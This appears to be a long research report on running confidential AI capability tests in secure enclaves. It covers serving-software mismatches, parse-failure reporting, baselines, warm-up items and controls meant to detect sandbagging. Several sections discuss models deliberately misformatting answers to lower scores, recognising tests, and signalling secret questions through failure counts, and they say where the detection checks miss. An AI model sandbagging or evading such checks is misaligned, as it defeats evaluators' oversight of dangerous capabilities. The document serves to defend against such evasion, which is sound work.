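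After repairs to the template, the contributor ran the benchmark again. The post reports 971 successful calls in its text but 1,007 in its table, and doesn't explain the difference. The table's 1,007 valid and 318 invalid calls do add up to its listed total of 1,325. Both figures for successful calls are more than four times the original 218 but well short of Moonshot's. Some of the invalid calls were to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with a constrained decoder, which vLLM lacked at the time.

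These failures were unintentional. The contributor wanted to match Moonshot's numbers, Moonshot's engineers corrected their files quickly, and vLLM's developers had a sound reason for filtering the settings. But in a confidential test, the score would be just as low if an evaluated party had noticed these mistakes and left them in.

vLLM has since taken on more of this work itself. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the template is a Python program that builds the sequence of tokens directly, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how the engine supplies its own version of that program along with a matching parser. That should prevent some mismatches. It also means that an evaluator who wants to check the template has a program to review.

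### Checking a host against a reference service

Moonshot wrote the benchmark in that story because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosting companies and customers had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. The company has since expanded it into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with Kimi K2.6 and describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

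The verifier first checks that the host enforces the prescribed settings, such as the temperature (how random the choice of tokens is), and runs no benchmarks until every check has passed. This order makes sense because Moonshot had found that misused sampling settings caused a significant portion of the strange scores users reported.

The verifier then compares the host's behaviour with that of Moonshot's own service on the same prompts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation with 2,000 public prompts, measures how far the two agree on *when* to call a tool. If the host calls a tool on *H* requests, the reference calls one on *R* requests, and both do so on *B* of them, the agreement is

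F1 = 2*B* / (*H* + *R*)

This score is 1 when the host and the reference service call tools on the same requests, and 0 when they never call tools on the same request. EvalScope gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark. The mark is probably well below 1 because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so even two runs of the reference service would differ. EvalScope also reports the share of calls whose arguments match the required structure.

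The agreement score would have revealed the problem with the first vLLM run, even though that run produced so few malformed calls. It attempted 248 calls, against about 1,290 on the reference service. Even if all 248 had been made on the right requests, F1 would have been only 0.32 (496/1,538). The repaired run scored 0.84.

Moonshot's full suite adds benchmarks for particular faults. One is a set of mathematics problems with very long answers, which catches memory bugs and compression damage that short tests miss. The suite takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight chips each. Fireworks says that its Kimi K2.5 service matched Moonshot's across the suite. Fireworks is assessing its own product, but it also frankly lists the defects it found.

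All of this depends on a reference that someone has reason to keep working properly. Moonshot wants its model to look capable, so its own service is a good reference for judging other hosts. A developer that wants a low score has no such reason, so a setup it prepares specially for the test is a poor reference. The service it sells is a better one, because customers would soon complain about unusable answers.

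### Matching the tested software to the deployed version

Attestation doesn't show that customers get the same serving software that ran in the enclave. A party could submit a build with a short length limit and sell one without it, and every signature would still be valid. Reading the code might reveal such a limit, but in the 2026 double-blind pilot the evaluator had to accept some code it couldn't inspect.

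The direct remedy is to make the party prove that the two versions match. It could run its commercial service in attested hardware too, and the evaluator could then compare the two versions' hashes. This gives up little secrecy, because a hash reveals only when the code changes.

The fingerprint has to cover more than the engine. Tang and Zheng found that vLLM rejected their tool request when launched with its default options, but accepted it once they added two launch options. Pape and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a score from a self-hosted model also report the engine and its version, the numerical precision, the hardware, the sampling settings and how the template was handled. The same list would specify what has to match.

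An exact match will often be impractical because large services spread one model over many machines. For instance, vLLM can serve Kimi K3 with one group of machines processing prompts and another generating replies, whereas the pilot ran a small model on a single chip. It seems a reasonable compromise to require identical templates, parsers and settings but allow differences in how the work is spread over machines. This leaves some numerical differences between engines, which can change individual answers.

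A model may also be deployed in several versions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* finds an average gap of 2.4 points between the scores four models get through their programming interfaces and through their chatbots. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that companies hosting the same open model differ in how much text they accept and how they report errors. The evaluator therefore has to name the service the score is meant to describe. If the model isn't on sale yet, there is no deployed service to match, so the evaluator can at most get a promise that the tested software will be shipped, and check this after the release.

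### Public questions inside and outside the enclave

An evaluator can also compare behaviour without reading any code, as the vendor verifier does. It puts the same public questions to the model in the enclave and to the service that customers use, then compares the scores and the share of unreadable answers. The evaluator should buy access to that service as an ordinary customer, so that the party can't prepare a special version for it.

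If 2% of 500 answers are unreadable outside and 10% of 500 are unreadable inside, and the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so an 8-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. Small gaps are harder to detect, and a model just above a threshold needs only a few failures to fall below it. If eleven more answers were unreadable inside than outside, raising the share from 2% to 4.2%, the gap would be about twice its standard error, and a comparison of this size would miss it roughly half the time. Using more questions would help, and public questions are easy to obtain.

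The evaluator also has to allow for innocent differences between engines. With the same weights and no randomness in token choice, Pape and colleagues found scores up to 16.6 points apart between engines, and in one case an engine's answers differed from the reference on 27% of questions. Much of the largest gap came from default settings that anyone could correct. A gap of that size needs explaining if a party has declared that the software inside and outside is the same. If it has declared two different engines, the gap might be innocent, and the next step is to align the settings and repeat the comparison.

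None of this exposes the secret questions, but software or a model could recognise public questions and treat them normally while failing on the confidential ones. An evaluator can make that harder by writing new questions in the style of the secret set and using those for the comparison. The evaluator loses some good questions this way, because they are no longer secret once it sends them to the outside service, but it would be a mistake to rely instead on a famous benchmark that every developer has seen.

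Outputs can be compared as well as scores. Li and colleagues point to Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of outputs plausibly come from the same model. A program in the enclave could take in the outside service's answers, run such a test against the inside ones, and release only the result, which would keep the inside transcripts confidential. Someone would still have to trace any significant difference to its source, because the test responds to changes in the software as well as the weights.

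### A template and parser from someone else

The evaluator could instead supply the riskiest parts, the template and parser, or have a neutral organisation do so. The party could then no longer lose answers through its own defects in those parts, and both sides could inspect the code if it were public.

An outsider's software, however, may not suit the model. In Wang and Sang's experiment, a template and a parser each worked as designed but recovered nothing because they didn't fit together. Using one format for every model doesn't solve this. Tang and Zheng replaced the engines' built-in tool channel with plain-text instructions that were the same for every model. Llama-3.2 made valid calls 44% of the time on average, compared with 82% when it kept the built-in channel and received the same text as a hint. Qwen models did about as well or better with plain text alone. A neutral format could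 therefore understate a model's ability by accident, and it would let a party with a low score blame the format.

This remedy also requires the evaluated party to disclose the most. To write the template, the neutral organisation must know which markers the model was trained on and how the model separates its reasoning from its answer. This information is public for open models, but a company with a closed model may consider it a trade secret. For a model like Kimi K3, the information amounts to a whole program. The evaluated party could instead write the template and let the neutral organisation test it on public questions inside the enclave. This would keep the code private but bring back some of the original risk.

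The parser is easier to hand over than the template because it depends only on the format of a finished answer, which the evaluator chooses anyway. The evaluator can also fix the length limit, stop rule and sampling settings in the test agreement, provided that the party can object to values that would severely impair its model's performance. These settings are mostly a few numbers and reveal almost nothing. Fixing them, taking over the parser, and checking the party's own template against its commercial service on fresh questions would address most of the failures described here, with a modest burden on either side.

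Pape and colleagues also advise benchmark operators to run a test on both a fast engine and a standard reference engine where they can, and to publish the difference. In an enclave, this would double the computing bill, and it might be impossible for a closed model that runs only on its developer's engine. It is a good check for an open model, because a party that used its serving software to lower the score would have to explain why the same weights did better on another engine.

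## Reporting parse-failure rates: what the number can reveal

Suppose a model takes a confidential test of 500 questions and the enclave releases a score of 60%. The evaluator knows that 300 answers were marked right, but not why the other 200 weren't. If the enclave also releases the number of parse failures, the evaluator might learn that 80 answers were wrong and 120 were unreadable, a very different result from 200 wrong answers.

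### What the report should contain

The report should give the score, the number of parse failures, and the number due to each cause. Four causes cover nearly everything:

| Cause | What the grader finds | Example on the lamp question |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The output hit the length limit before a complete answer | 50 crates × 25 lamps = |
| No answer | The output ended by itself without the required marker | The answer is 1250. |
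| Several answers | Two or more different answers in the required form | 1250 in one box, 1520 in another |
| Invalid syntax | The marker is there, but its contents aren't an answer the test allows | An empty box |

The grader should check for truncation first. In *CAVEWOMAN*, a study of models made to write tersely (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), the model Kimi-K2.6 returned empty text on 99–100% of questions because it had used its whole allowance of 300 tokens or fewer on hidden reasoning. A grader that looked only at the text would record these outputs as "no answer". Recording them as truncated would show that the length limit caused the failures, and the two parties could then raise it.

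Requests that the engine rejects need their own line, since the model never produced an output. Most refusals will be counted as "no answer" unless a judge model inside the enclave classifies them.

Many graders are too lax about invalid syntax. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks, using a grader that extracts whatever follows "Final answer:". On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, extraction failed on only 0.1% of Qwen-3 32B's outputs, but the model lost 27.9 points of accuracy at the next step, when the grader compared the extracted text with the stored letter. For example, "B) Paris" passes extraction but is then marked wrong because it isn't exactly "B". A program can catch this without the answer key by checking that the extracted text is one of the permitted letters. Without that check, the reported failure rate can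 be close to zero even when formatting greatly lowers the model's score.

The evaluator also needs the failures broken down by subject, because the overall rate can hide a cluster of failures in one subject. If 20 of the 50 questions on one dangerous subject fail and 2% of the rest do, the overall rate is under 6%, but the rate in that subject is 40%.

Evaluators should also break down the failure rate by difficulty, because accidental failures usually become more common as questions get harder. In the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, Qwen-3 32B failed on 0.6% of the GSM8K school problems, 6.3% of the MATH competition problems, and half of the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition. Failures aimed at lowering the score should fall mostly on questions that are easy for the model. A failure rate that drops as questions get harder is a warning sign, though some weak models show the same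 pattern without sandbagging. EuroLLM 1.7B, for example, failed on 98.7% of easy school science questions and 83.0% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA. The evaluator should sort the questions by difficulty before the test, for instance by how many reference models answer each one correctly.

### How much the extra numbers leak

The number of parse failures out of 500 questions carries at most about nine bits, as much as the answers to nine yes-or-no questions, and so does the score. Together they have 125,751 possible combinations, or about 17 bits, while the answer key to 500 four-option questions takes 1,000 bits.

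This ceiling matters because the evaluated party controls the model, and the model sees the questions. A cautious evaluator has to assume that the model could use its failures to signal something about the questions to its owner. Whatever code the two had arranged, a single count could not carry more than nine bits. More detailed reports raise the ceiling:

| What the enclave releases besides the score | Most it can carry |
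|---|---|
| Total number of failures | 9 bits |
| Totals for each of four causes | 31 bits |
| Totals for each of ten subjects with 50 questions | 57 bits |
| Pass or fail for each question | 500 bits |

An honest model would leak far less than the 9-bit ceiling for a single total, because most of the possible counts are very unlikely. But the ceilings add up over repeated runs, so ten reports with one total each could carry up to 90 bits. The parties should agree to one report per model version.

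Counting bits doesn't capture everything a report reveals, because the layout of a table can also give away secrets. A row labelled with a particular toxin and the figure "12 questions" would show the evaluated party what to train its model on, or what to make it forget. A row with a single question would reveal whether the model's answer to that question was readable. Subtracting the figures in two reports on tests that differ by one question would reveal the same thing. A party that knows its model's habits can also infer what a test contains. If the model tends to run out of room on long calculations, the number of truncated outputs in each subject shows roughly where the long calculations are.

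The evaluator could avoid most of this by using broad subject names it has already published and setting a minimum of perhaps 50 questions for each row. Dividing the questions by both subject and difficulty would make the groups too small, since ten subjects and three difficulty levels would leave an average of fewer than 17 questions per group.

The enclave could also send the total to both sides but the detailed table only to the evaluator, who wrote the questions and so would learn nothing new about them. The table would reveal little about the evaluated party's model, since it describes formatting habits that any customer could observe. If the evaluator made an accusation, the evaluated party would probably want to see the evidence, but the evaluator could then disclose only the row in dispute.

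### How often honest models fail

A count of parse failures means little unless the evaluator knows how many to expect. Four studies from 2026 measured failure rates from zero to 100% in models that nobody had asked to underperform.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues provide the broadest data. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" and allowed it 2,048 tokens. These are some of the percentages of outputs from which their grader could extract nothing:

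| Model | ARC-Challenge (school science) | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.1 | 2.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6 | 94.1 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

Larger models tend to have fewer parse failures, but there are big exceptions. Llama-3 70B had none on the school science questions, yet its answers failed to parse on more than 90% of MATH problems. For Llama-3 8B, the MATH figure was below 20%. An evaluator who had seen only the 70B model's multiple-choice results would have badly misjudged how it would do on MATH.

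The prompt can affect the parse-failure rate even more than the model does. Adeyemi and colleagues measured how often their grader could extract an answer from eight models on five datasets under two kinds of prompt, a total of 80 combinations. Before they asked for any shortening, the grader could read fewer than 95% of the outputs in 45 of the 80. The lowest figure was 3.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The prompt in that case asked for an accurate and complete answer without naming a format, and the output stopped at 400 tokens. Because unreadable answers counted as wrong, Sonnet scored 1.0%. It scored 88.2% with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step and finish with a line starting "Answer:".

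Asking for a specific format doesn't always make a model's answers parseable. When the prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, the grader could parse only 49% of the outputs from Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. When Adeyemi and colleagues also told the model to leave out articles, prepositions and conjunctions, the parseable share rose to 88% and accuracy rose from 36.5% to 71.9%. They sensibly don't count this as better reasoning. They report an improvement from terse writing only where the grader could already parse at least 95% of the ordinary answers.

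The same outputs can also produce very different failure rates under different graders. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, collected 84,416 answers to GSM8K questions from each of three models. The prompt asked for the final number after four hash signs. If the grader didn't find them, it looked for a boxed answer, then for the words "the answer is", and finally took the last number in the output. It failed to find a number in fewer than 0.1% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and in none from the other two models. But only 1.6% of the Llama outputs had the hash signs, compared with 84.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.9% for Tülu-3-8B. A grader that accepted only the hash-sign format would have reported a failure rate of over 98% for Llama.

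Llama models of this size can follow other formats. When the prompt asked for "Final answer:", the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested on the same benchmark gave answers that couldn't be parsed only 1.2% of the time. The two studies also used different sampling settings and length limits, but these seem unlikely to explain a 97-point gap.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, applied four extraction rules in turn to outputs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Across 13 models, the first rule extracted an answer from between 72.75% and 99.75% of outputs. After all four rules, no model's failure rate was above 0.01%. That rate is misleadingly low because the last rule takes the final sentence of the output, whatever it contains. For one DeepSeek model, 17% of outputs reached that rule. A grader that always extracts something can't detect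 parse failures, so results from a grader with fallback rules should include the number of outputs each rule handled.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well format their answers more reliably, but the results for Llama-3 70B and Sonnet are a good reason to measure whether they do.

### What the missing answers could have added

Even without a baseline, the count puts limits on the score. Take the test with 300 right answers, 80 wrong and 120 unreadable. If every unreadable answer was wrong, the model's score is 300 out of 500, or 60%. If every one was right, the score is 420 out of 500, or 84%. With *R* right answers and *U* unreadable ones among *N* questions, the score the model would have got from a grader that could read everything lies between

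*R* / *N* and (*R* + *U*) / *N*

The gap between the two limits equals the failure rate, which is 24 points here. Schnabl and colleagues tested a small Llama model in an enclave and could not read about 52 of its answers, so its score could be anywhere from 51.4% to 61.8%.

These limits show when the parse failures matter. If a rule restricts models that score 60% or more, the model with 300 right answers is restricted whatever the 120 unreadable outputs contained. If the threshold is 70%, the model could fall on either side. The limits don't account for the possibility that some of the 80 readable wrong answers were deliberate, or for luck in the choice of questions.

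Data from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show that it is unsafe to narrow the range by assuming that the unreadable answers were about as good as the readable ones. That assumption would put the model's score at 79%, because it got 300 of its 380 readable answers right. The researchers had a second model judge every output for correctness regardless of format, and its verdicts agreed with those of human markers 97.5% of the time. They also report how many points of accuracy each model lost to unreadable answers. Dividing those points by the failure rate gives the share of unreadable answers that were right.

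On GSM8K, 25.4% of Llama-3 70B's answers were unreadable and accuracy fell by 24.2 points, so about 95% of the unreadable answers were right. That share was 78% for the same model on MATH, but only 13% for Llama-3 8B on the same MATH problems. It was 17% for Qwen-3 32B on GPQA, although that figure is based on a few dozen outputs at most.

An unreadable answer can come from a model that solves the problem but gives its answer in the wrong format, or from one that never reaches an answer because the problem is too hard. Most of the 70B model's failures must be of the first kind, since the judge found correct answers in them. If a model is sandbagging by misformatting answers to questions it could have answered, the true score should be close to the upper limit of 84%. The estimate of 79% is then too low, so it is least reliable in the case that worries the evaluator.

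### Agreeing on a baseline

No single limit on the parse-failure rate would be fair to every model. With a limit of 2%, 25 of the 36 models would have passed on MMLU, but only five on GPQA. None would have passed on MATH, where the lowest rate was 2.9%.

The two parties can still agree on how to measure the model's baseline parse-failure rate. Before the confidential test, the evaluator tests the model on questions that don't need to stay secret, using the same weights, serving software, prompt, length limit and grader. These questions should match the secret ones in format, subject and difficulty. Warm-up tasks that demand the format but almost no knowledge would miss the failures that come with hard questions. If anyone later changes the prompt or the grader, the parties have to measure again, because either change can move the rate from near zero to near 100%.

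Estimating the failure rate precisely takes a large sample. Ten failures in 500 questions give a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%. With 100 failures in 5,000, the range narrows to roughly 1.6% to 2.4%. An estimate that is too low can make an honest model look suspicious. If the parties agree on 2% but the model's honest rate on the secret questions is 4%, it will produce 16 or more failures in 500 about 85% of the time, a count that would be rare if the true rate were 2%.

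A party that wants a low score would prefer a high baseline, because this leaves more room to hide extra failures. At a 2% baseline, the evaluator expects 10 failures and would become suspicious at 16. At 10%, it expects 50 and wouldn't become suspicious until about 62. The parties should therefore reduce a high rate on the public questions before the test, by specifying the format more clearly, allowing more tokens, or fixing the grader. A baseline of 2% or less seems a reasonable target for multiple-choice and short-answer tests, since many models already meet it on MMLU. Hard mathematics may need a higher baseline, which would make the check for extra failures less sensitive.

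### Testing the count against the baseline

If the agreed baseline is 2%, an honest model should produce about 10 failures in 500 questions, with a standard deviation of about three. If failures are independent, the chance of 16 or more is about 5%, and the chance of 22 or more is below 0.1%.

The 120 failures in the running example are 35 standard deviations above what the evaluator expected, so chance can't explain them. They don't prove intent, because a bad template or a strict parser can spoil as many answers. But something has changed since the parties measured the baseline, and the evaluated party has to explain it. Chance also couldn't explain the roughly 52 failures that Schnabl and colleagues saw if the baseline were 2%, but that many would be ordinary for a model whose honest failure rate is 10%.

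The test is much weaker for a model just above the threshold. Suppose a model would have scored 61%, with its honest failures already included. It gets 305 answers right, so six extra failures on questions it could have answered bring it down to 299, just below the line at 60%. Its expected total is then about 16 failures. The table shows how likely the evaluator is to notice if it reacts to 16 failures or, more cautiously, to 22:

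| Score without deliberate failures | Extra failures needed | Expected total | Chance of 16 or more | Chance of 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 6 | 16 | 53% | 4% |
| 62% | 11 | 21 | 97% | 39% |
| 65% | 26 | 35 | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 101 | 109 | 100% | 100% |

A model at 65% or above can't use deliberate format failures to fall below the threshold without being detected. If an evaluator flags models with 16 or more failures, it will miss a model at 61% nearly half the time. It will also wrongly flag about one honest model in twenty, so if it tests 20 honest models, it will probably flag at least one. Raising the cutoff to 22 failures almost eliminates false alarms, but the evaluator will then hardly ever catch the model at 61%.

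Breaking failures down by subject can help if the extra failures are concentrated in one subject. Suppose a test has ten subjects with 50 questions each, and the evaluator expects one failure per subject. The chance that any subject has five or more failures is about 3%, so six deliberate failures in one subject would stand out. The breakdown adds little if those six are scattered across subjects.

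Close to the threshold, the limits on the score are more useful than the test. With 299 right answers and 16 unreadable ones, the model's score lies between 59.8% and 63%, so the evaluator can't be sure that the model is below the 60% threshold. The evaluator can conclude this without deciding whether anyone meant to lower the score. The same uncertainty affects some models that aren't sandbagging, because one with 295 right answers and an ordinary 10 failures also has a range that reaches past 60%. The parties should agree beforehand how to handle such cases, either with a second set of questions or by having a person read the unreadable answers inside the enclave.

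## Warm-up tasks: showing that the model can use the format

If 120 of 500 answers are unreadable, the evaluated party can say that its model is bad at the required format. Warm-up tasks test this claim by requiring the same answer format as the real test but almost no knowledge or reasoning. If the model formats all of them correctly, the party can no longer give that explanation.

### Designing the items

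A warm-up task should use the same prompt template, the same instructions and the same form of answer as the confidential questions. Some of the tasks should also make the model write as much before the answer as a real question would. Here are three examples for a test that asks for working and then a number in a box:

- *Supplied answer*: "The answer to this question is 1250. Give it in the required form."
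- *Trivial question*: "One crate holds 25 lamps. How many lamps are in one crate?"
- *Long copy*: the prompt contains a page of finished working that ends in 1250, and the model has to copy the page and then box the last number.

The third task can show whether the model still boxes its answer after a page of calculation, which the first two can't because they need only a line of output.

Tasks that look trivial to people can be hard for models. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. The models lost count abruptly, at a median of 50 items. Two models asked only to copy such a row also started making mistakes after a few hundred items. A long copying task should therefore use ordinary varied text, and the evaluator should try every warm-up item on several other models first.

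The warm-up tasks also need the same variety of answers as the confidential test. If a tenth of the confidential answers are fractions, a warm-up with only whole-number answers won't show whether the grader can read the model's fractions.

### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose the model completes 300 warm-up tasks without a parse failure. If its true failure rate on such tasks is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. For *n* tasks without a failure, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, so 100 tasks would only put the rate below about 3%.

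This calculation treats the items as independent. Three hundred copies of one sentence with only the numbers changed are closer to a single observation, so the items should vary in wording and length.

The model had 0 format failures in 300 warm-up tasks and 120 in 500 confidential questions. If the failures had fallen at random among all 800 items, the chance of all 120 landing in the confidential test would be less than one in a billion billion billion, so luck can't explain the difference.

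But the same comparison would also make honest models look guilty. Suppose a model makes format errors on 10 of the 500 confidential questions, an ordinary 2%. If errors were equally likely on every question, the chance that all ten would occur in the confidential test is still under 1%. Honest models fail more often on hard questions than on trivial ones, so an evaluator should expect a statistically significant gap between the warm-up and the confidential test.

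### Separate session or mixed items

The evaluator can run the warm-up as a separate session before the test, or scatter its items unmarked among the confidential questions.

A separate warm-up session is better for finding faults because nothing in it is secret. Both parties can read every output and fix a broken template or an overly strict parser before the model sees any confidential question. However, the evaluated party's software can easily tell when the warm-up has ended.

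Warm-up items mixed in with the real questions run under the same conditions, with the same system prompt and in the same session. The grader reports failures on the warm-up items as a separate total. With 300 items, this total adds at most 8.2 bits to what the enclave releases.

It is worth giving the model trivial items both in a separate session and during the test, because comparing the results can rule out difficulty as an explanation for unreadable answers. Suppose the model boxes every trivial answer in the separate session but leaves a quarter of them unreadable during the test. The trivial items didn't become harder, so something about the test session must have changed how the model or its software behaved.

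### From a failure rate to intent

A clean warm-up followed by 120 unreadable answers suggests the following argument:

1. The model can produce the required format.
2. The harder content of the confidential questions doesn't explain the failures.
3. The serving software and the grader were the same in both parts.
4. Therefore, the failures were deliberate.

The warm-up supports the first premise well, as long as its items resemble the real ones in length and form of answer.

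Attestation supports the third premise by showing that the same code ran throughout. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used an ordinary online service to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard mathematics problems while it filled in an elaborate answer form. The model scored 93% at first, but 60% and 63% in later runs of the same test. Fan blames a change in the company's serving software, which an outside customer can't confirm. In an enclave, the hash would show whether the software had changed.

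Identical code can still affect easy and hard questions differently. A 500-token limit never affects a one-line answer but could cut off most long ones, so the evaluator has to check the causes of the failures as well as the hash.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument works by elimination and other explanations remain. For example, safety training might make a model's answers to weapons questions erratic, which could plausibly explain why two Llama 3.1 models misformatted such answers more often when the user sounded like a criminal. Evaluators can locate a model's failures by comparing failure rates, but they need more evidence to determine the cause.

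The second premise causes the most trouble in practice, because hard questions really can make honest models break the format.

### How difficulty affects formatting

Fan tested four models on 100 easy problems from GSM8K and 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH competition set. In one condition, a short prompt asked the model to think step by step and give a number. In another, a prompt of 1,774 characters required JSON, a notation for structured data, with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification, and the final answer. A third prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose, which separates the cost of the format from the cost of long instructions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

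| Model | Easy, short prompt | Easy, JSON | Hard, short prompt | Hard, prose | Hard, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 | 92.0 | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.0 | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Using the JSON format did not lower Haiku's score on easy problems but cut it by 36 points on hard ones. An evaluator who had tested the format only on easy problems would have had no warning of the drop.

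Fan reports no parse failures among the completed responses, but the grader took the last number in the output when it couldn't find the answer field, so it could extract something from almost any output. Haiku hit the 2,048-token output limit on 49% of the hard JSON problems, and 45 of the 49 truncated answers were wrong. A strict grader would probably have failed to parse most of those 49. Haiku's parse-failure rate on hard problems would then have been about twice the 24% in the running example, even though nobody had asked it to underperform.

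Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens fixed most of this. Haiku then hit the limit on only 2% of the problems, and its accuracy rose to 84.0%.

GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it hardly helped. Its 28-point loss came from wrong answers that the grader could read. Fan argues that filling in the form competes with reasoning when a problem is close to the hardest a model can solve. This may explain the wrong answers, but it doesn't explain unreadable ones. So this experiment is strong evidence that difficulty causes truncation, but weaker evidence about other kinds of parse failure.

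Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested three models on 90 prompts, each combining a task with a format rule that a program could check, such as a required closing phrase. The models followed the rule 86–89% of the time. Compliance fell by 2.5 to 10.7 points when Mittal added one grade-school arithmetic problem to each prompt, and by 17 to 19 points with five. It fell most for rules about the end of the answer, although only six prompts tested each kind of rule. That is a bad sign for tests that require a boxed final answer, because the model has to follow the boxing instruction after finishing everything else.

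Mittal also found that compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt stated the rule prominently at the start and ended with a reminder. Those prompts left out the original task, so the lighter workload may account for some of the improvement. Still, a one-line reminder is easy to add, and every confidential test should probably include one.

Two other studies link format failures to the limits of a model's ability. In *CogniLoad* (2025), models, especially smaller ones, stopped answering in the required format as logic puzzles got longer and harder. Dai and Fan found that once models had lost count and were guessing round numbers, they also began to break the instruction to reply with a single number.

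A simpler format reduces the problem. When Fan cut the JSON form down to one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3% on the hard problems. Letting it reason freely before filling in the full form recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. A test that asks for free-form working and one boxed number already has a simple format and room to reason, so an honest model is less likely to fail on it than on Fan's full form.

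### A second control: hard but harmless questions

An evaluator can control for difficulty by adding a second set of questions that are as hard as the confidential ones and use the same format, but are unrelated to dangerous abilities. For a test about pathogens, these might be questions about plant metabolism.

Suppose there are 500 of these control questions. If 110 of the model's answers to them are unreadable, the 120 failures on the confidential test look like an effect of difficulty. If only 10 are unreadable, difficulty isn't a good explanation. With 10 failures on the control, chance would produce 25 or more on an equally hard set of 500 in fewer than 1% of comparisons, so it is reasonable to flag the model at 25. Like the baseline check, this can still miss a model just above a threshold.

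The comparison depends on how closely the evaluator matches the two sets of questions in difficulty for the tested model. That model's ability on the confidential subject is still unknown, but the evaluator can match questions by how many reference models answer them correctly and how much working those models write. A program inside the enclave can then check whether the tested model's answers to the two sets were about equally long.

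Haroen and colleagues avoided the matching problem by asking the same harmless questions with and without a note that called them a dangerous-capability test. But this measures only the effect of the note. A model that doesn't believe the note may behave normally on these questions and still fail on dangerous ones.

Both controls assume that a sandbagging model won't sandbag on the harmless questions. A model that deliberately breaks the format on every hard question would have the same failure rate on both sets, so it would look like an honest model that struggles with hard questions.

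An experiment on a related method shows how much this matters. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, adapted a statistical method from human testing. It estimates the chance that a model passes an item as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If a model fails items that are easy for its level and passes harder ones, its pattern of results is improbable and the method flags it.

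The researchers tried this on a safety benchmark, where "passing" meant refusing a harmful request, and prompted models to be more cautious than usual because they were being tested. They set the cutoff to flag 10% of ordinary models. The method caught 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only one category of harm, but just 35% of those in which it changed its behaviour on everything. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs in which it changed its behaviour on everything.

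The same logic applies to format failures, although that test involved prompted caution rather than spoiled answers. Comparing parts of one test can reveal failures concentrated in one part. To find failures spread over the whole test, the evaluator needs a result from elsewhere, such as the service ordinary customers use. The method would suit the control questions better than the secret ones because it needs many models to have already answered each item.

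### Models that recognise the warm-up

A model that can tell warm-up tasks from real questions can format its warm-up answers correctly and deliberately break the format on the real ones. Passing the warm-up therefore doesn't show that the model will try to follow the format in the real test. This is less of a problem when the evaluator compares format failure rates on the two sets of tasks, because the model's good warm-up formatting creates a gap that the evaluator can see.

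Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of 13 benchmarks from transcripts of ordinary use. They scored above 0.75, which roughly means that a model shown one transcript of each kind would rate the benchmark transcript as more likely to be a test over three-quarters of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Distinguishing a question about a crate of lamps from one about pathogens is presumably much easier.

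A shared template removes the prompt's format as a clue that the model is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), earlier research found that some apparent signs of test awareness inside models mostly tracked the prompt's format, although a real signal remained after controlling for format. Format may also matter less for stronger models, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely more on context.

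Mixing trivial items in with the real ones helps when the context of the test, rather than the content of an item, triggers the failures. If the software or the model behaves differently after the first 300 requests, or whenever the system prompt names a certain test, the trivial items will fail along with the real ones and expose the change. Mixing also helps against a model that spoils a fixed share of all its outputs during the test.

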